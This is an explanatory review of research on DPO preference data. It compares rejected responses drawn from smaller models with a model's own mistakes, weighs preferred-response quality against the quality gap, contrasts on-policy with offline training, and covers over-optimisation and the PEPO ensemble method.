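Developers who train a model on a stronger model's answers often use the model's own wrong answers as the rejected responses, expecting it to learn most from its own mistakes. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming problems with four Qwen2.5 models in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They trained each model with SFT on 75,752 correct GPT-4o solutions, then with DPO on 24,248 new problems. GPT-4o wrote the preferred solution to each new problem, and only the source of the rejected one varied. Every rejected solution failed at least one automatic test.

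The table gives the percentage of correct solutions on 5,000 held-out problems, with four sampled attempts at each. "Further SFT" means training on the preferred solutions alone.

| Model | SFT | Further SFT | DPO, own mistakes after SFT | DPO, own mistakes before SFT | DPO, smaller models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
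| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

Training on mistakes by smaller Qwen models gave better results than training on the model's own mistakes in all 18 combinations, and the sampling error of each figure is at most 0.7 points. For the two smallest models, DPO on their own mistakes gave worse results than no DPO. Using the smaller models also took less compute, an estimated 1% to 50% of that needed to use the model's own mistakes. Results on mathematics and on other programming benchmarks mostly agreed with these findings.

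The advantage depends on how the model generates its answers. With greedy decoding, the 7B model solved 58.6% of problems after training on its own post-SFT mistakes and 60.5% after training on those of a 0.5B model. With sampling, the gap widened to 5.8 points. For the 72B model, greedy decoding almost eliminated the advantage over training on its own pre-SFT mistakes. Training on its own mistakes therefore seems to harm a model's less probable answers more than its most probable one.

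Cai and colleagues then tested what made a rejected solution useful to the 14B model. Using length-matched gibberish as the rejected solution gave 60.9%, no better than further SFT. Wrong solutions taken from other problems gave 62.0%, and wrong solutions to the same problem gave 62.6%. So about 60% of the gain over gibberish did not require the chosen and rejected responses to answer the same prompt. Relative preference optimisation always computes a rejected response's probability under its own prompt, so this experiment does not test it.

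Their explanation is that a model's own mistakes are often near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the essential step wrong. A program that fails only when every number is negative shares most of its logic with the correct one, so DPO has less to contrast. Near misses also tend to be more probable under the reference model. To test whether that probability matters, the team drew eight wrong solutions to each problem from a 1.5B model and selected either the less probable or the more probable ones, keeping length and the share of tests passed about equal. The less probable ones gave 63.1% and the more probable ones 61.9%.

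This need not contradict Gate-DPO, which weakens the push on improbable rejected responses because suppressing them can do harm. Gate-DPO's gate only begins to close near a probability of 10%. Under the 7B model's reference, a typical token had a probability of about 69% in the 0.5B model's mistakes and 91% in the 7B model's own post-SFT mistakes, so the gate would have left the push on both almost unchanged.

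### A better preferred response or a wider gap

Cai and colleagues kept the preferred responses fixed, but Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied both the preferred and the rejected responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released 8-billion-parameter model, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs.

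| Other response in the pair | Best response preferred to it | It preferred to the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5 | – |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Best | – | 36.5 |

Improving the preferred response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by only 2.9, which could be chance. A better preferred response also widens the gap between the two responses, so a second experiment tested the two effects separately. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was almost constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

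Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Where $\pi_w$ is close to zero, the ratio is small whatever the exact value of $\pi_l$. Giving rejected responses flaws that preferred responses never have therefore has little effect.

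The extreme case is a fixed set of good preferred responses paired with unfiltered samples from the current policy. When β is small, every pair has a weight near one half, and the average push on the rejected responses cancels because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

The remaining loss is SFT on the preferred responses with a weak KL penalty. The experimental results were consistent with this, with win rates of 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for SFT on the same preferred responses. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses reached 36.5%, so imitation alone could account for most of its gain on this benchmark. The cancellation doesn't apply to Cai and colleagues' experiment, because they generated the model's answers once, before DPO, and kept only the wrong ones.

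Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model. They labelled answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as preferred over answers from the 1.5B version, without checking which were better. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, whose preferred responses came from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. Imitating weak answers does not have this effect. In an earlier test, SFT on weaker models' preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

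A toy experiment shows how DPO can go beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop. The difference between preferred and rejected responses can thus teach a model a tendency that the preferred responses barely show, and the model may take it much too far.

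Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models. Benchmark scores rose with the gap in quality between preferred and rejected responses until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered mainly until it matched that of the model being trained. Two datasets made the model worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as the preferred responses, with the rejected ones coming from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training on these, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. Likelihood displacement is probably more damaging when even the rejected answers are better than what the model usually writes.

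The choice of benchmark may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Changing the preferred responses in Pan and colleagues' experiment raised the score by 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 1.1 on school mathematics and 3.4 on a test of general knowledge. Geng and colleagues averaged scores over many benchmarks like the last two. Pan and colleagues' poorest preferred responses may also have been poor enough that, according to Geng and colleagues' findings, quality still mattered.

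Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B. When a 3B model wrote all the rejected solutions, using stronger models to write the preferred ones hardly changed Nemotron's results in mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved its results in science and programming. A stronger writer both improves the preferred response and widens the gap between the two responses, so these results can't separate the two effects. The researchers also sorted pairs by whether their final answers were correct. More surprisingly, training raised accuracy in mathematics from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Part of the gain from DPO on such pairs therefore doesn't depend on the label favouring the correct answer.

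### Fixed pairs and fresh ones

Even high-quality fixed pairs provide direct evidence only about the responses they contain. As training changes the policy, it begins to generate responses unlike any in the pairs. A loss on fixed data can improve while these responses get worse, so it relies on the dataset covering what the trained model will generate. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. This can't be exactly true of a real network, because shared weights also move the probabilities of unseen responses, but no term in the loss directly raises the probability of a good response missing from the data.

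On-policy training replaces fixed responses with samples from the current model, which a reward model or another judge ranks. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared on-policy and offline training with the same IPO loss, using the on-policy version that Calandriello and colleagues had introduced that year. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons, while the on-policy version used the same comparisons to train a preference model, which labelled new samples. The on-policy version had the higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and usually the higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, even though the team had tuned the offline version more.

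Tang and colleagues found that neither wider coverage, which seems the natural explanation, nor the quality of the fixed responses could by itself account for the gap between online and offline training. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling preferred from rejected responses, but worse at writing good responses. The gap remained with larger policies and with losses that do not compare responses. Fixed data helped more when its responses resembled the SFT model's own.

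*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example with a one-parameter policy. Offline DPO settles at a parameter value between 0 and 2, while online DPO continues to 4, the edge of the allowed range, where the reward is higher. The example proves that training on fresh samples can change the solution DPO reaches, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how recent the samples need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own responses and varied the number of training steps between updates of the model that generated them. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A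 program marked the mathematics answers, and a reward model ranked the chat answers.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, responses from the starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Even the offline run used responses the model itself had written, so its 30-point disadvantage on AlpacaEval comes from stale responses, not from another model's style. Updating every 10 steps removed nearly all of that disadvantage, and in mathematics updating every 100 steps was enough, with a score of 58.9%. DPO's results differ far more between fresh and old responses than most losses differ from one another on the same fixed data.

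Fresh responses are not always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) tries all four orders of on-policy and off-policy data over two rounds of training. It attributes the results to a model benefiting more from other models' responses at first and more from its own later. Pan and colleagues found that fresh data could not make up for poor preferred responses. Adding 10% on-policy data to good pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, while adding it to pairs with poor preferred responses raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

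In theory, the shape of the loss should matter less when the training samples come from the current policy. The quadratic term in the expansion of DPO or IPO around a margin of zero then acts as a KL penalty, so the two losses differ mainly in its strength, which developers can adjust through β. The approximation breaks down at large margins, and it doesn't cover changes to the score, such as SimPO's use of the average log-probability per token.

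The experiments offer only indirect support. In mathematics, online DPO and GRPO were within sampling error of each other. On AlpacaEval, DPO led by 7.9 points, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare DPO with other pairwise losses, so their results do not show whether IPO or SimPO would also match DPO.

### Over-optimisation and a guarantee against it

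Training on fresh responses raises the policy's peak quality but does not prevent the decline that follows. As the policy moves further from the reference model, its answers first improve and then get worse, even though the training loss keeps falling. This over-optimisation occurs because the policy increasingly exploits errors in the labels or the reward model.

Tang and colleagues found this rise and fall with both online and offline IPO. They had already found it with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. IPO's limit on the margin is therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

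*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) reports the same pattern over repeated passes through UltraFeedback. On every model tested, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped markedly. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint.

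Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) divides the preference pairs into $L$ subsets and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate an answer, it gives each response the lowest probability that any policy assigns to it, apart from a correction that puts the probabilities on a common scale, and then renormalises. If three policies give a response 30%, 25% and 1%, it counts as 1%. A response that looks good only because of a few misleading pairs is unlikely to get a high probability from every policy.

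The guarantee concerns the KL-penalised reward $J$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, PEPO's shortfall from any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward, $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of prompts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible responses. $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. Suppose a prompt has three responses, which make up 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% of the data. A policy that always gives the first has a coefficient of about 2, while one that always gives the third has a coefficient of 100. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst coefficient of any policy, here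 100. PEPO's depends only on that of the policy it is compared with, so rare responses that a good policy never uses do not weaken it.

The proof makes the restrictive assumptions that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the policy can set every response's probability separately. It also needs enough subsets. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for $L$ gives 84 subsets, and $|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2$ is already a billion. A language model has far more possible responses. Barla and colleagues found two or three subsets sufficient, and in their main experiments combined the policies token by token as an approximation. The guarantee therefore explains the idea behind the method but doesn't cover the models they trained.

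With two or three subsets, PEPO's win rate rose and then stabilised. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model, compared with 69.7% for DPO with an added SFT term and 70.7% for χ²PO, another loss designed to prevent over-optimisation. Those two methods also have guarantees, but only when the developer knows which distribution the responses came from, as with samples from the reference model. UltraFeedback's responses came from many other models. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO's advantage shrinks when the reference model writes the responses, citing a small synthetic experiment. The ranking of these methods may therefore depend on which models wrote the responses.

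### The losses in published recipes

DPO remains the usual choice in published recipes. According to Geng and colleagues, the 2024 recipe for Tülu 3 began with 271,000 prompts. Strong open models answered them, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one before training with DPO. The labelling alone cost about $10,000. OLMo 2's developers built their preference data in nearly the same way, and Geng and colleagues matched that recipe too, using pairs from two small Qwen models.

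*OffSeeker* (2026) describes a more on-policy recipe for an agent that carries out long research tasks. After SFT, the model attempted each task several times, and a stronger model scored the attempts for logic, accuracy and overall quality. The developers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, then trained on the resulting 21,000 or so pairs with DPO. They chose offline training partly for performance and partly to avoid the cost of running the agent throughout reinforcement learning.

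A recipe like this is evidence that a loss works with a particular dataset, but not that it works better than other losses, unless the developers tried those too. Lee and colleagues tried both DPO and KTO, and chose DPO for their later experiments because it had consistently done better in preliminary runs. Geng and colleagues tried SimPO as well and found that it, too, could learn from weak pairs. Even then, if developers filter their pairs and set their learning rates while training with DPO, those choices will suit DPO and put any loss they try afterwards on the same data at a disadvantage.
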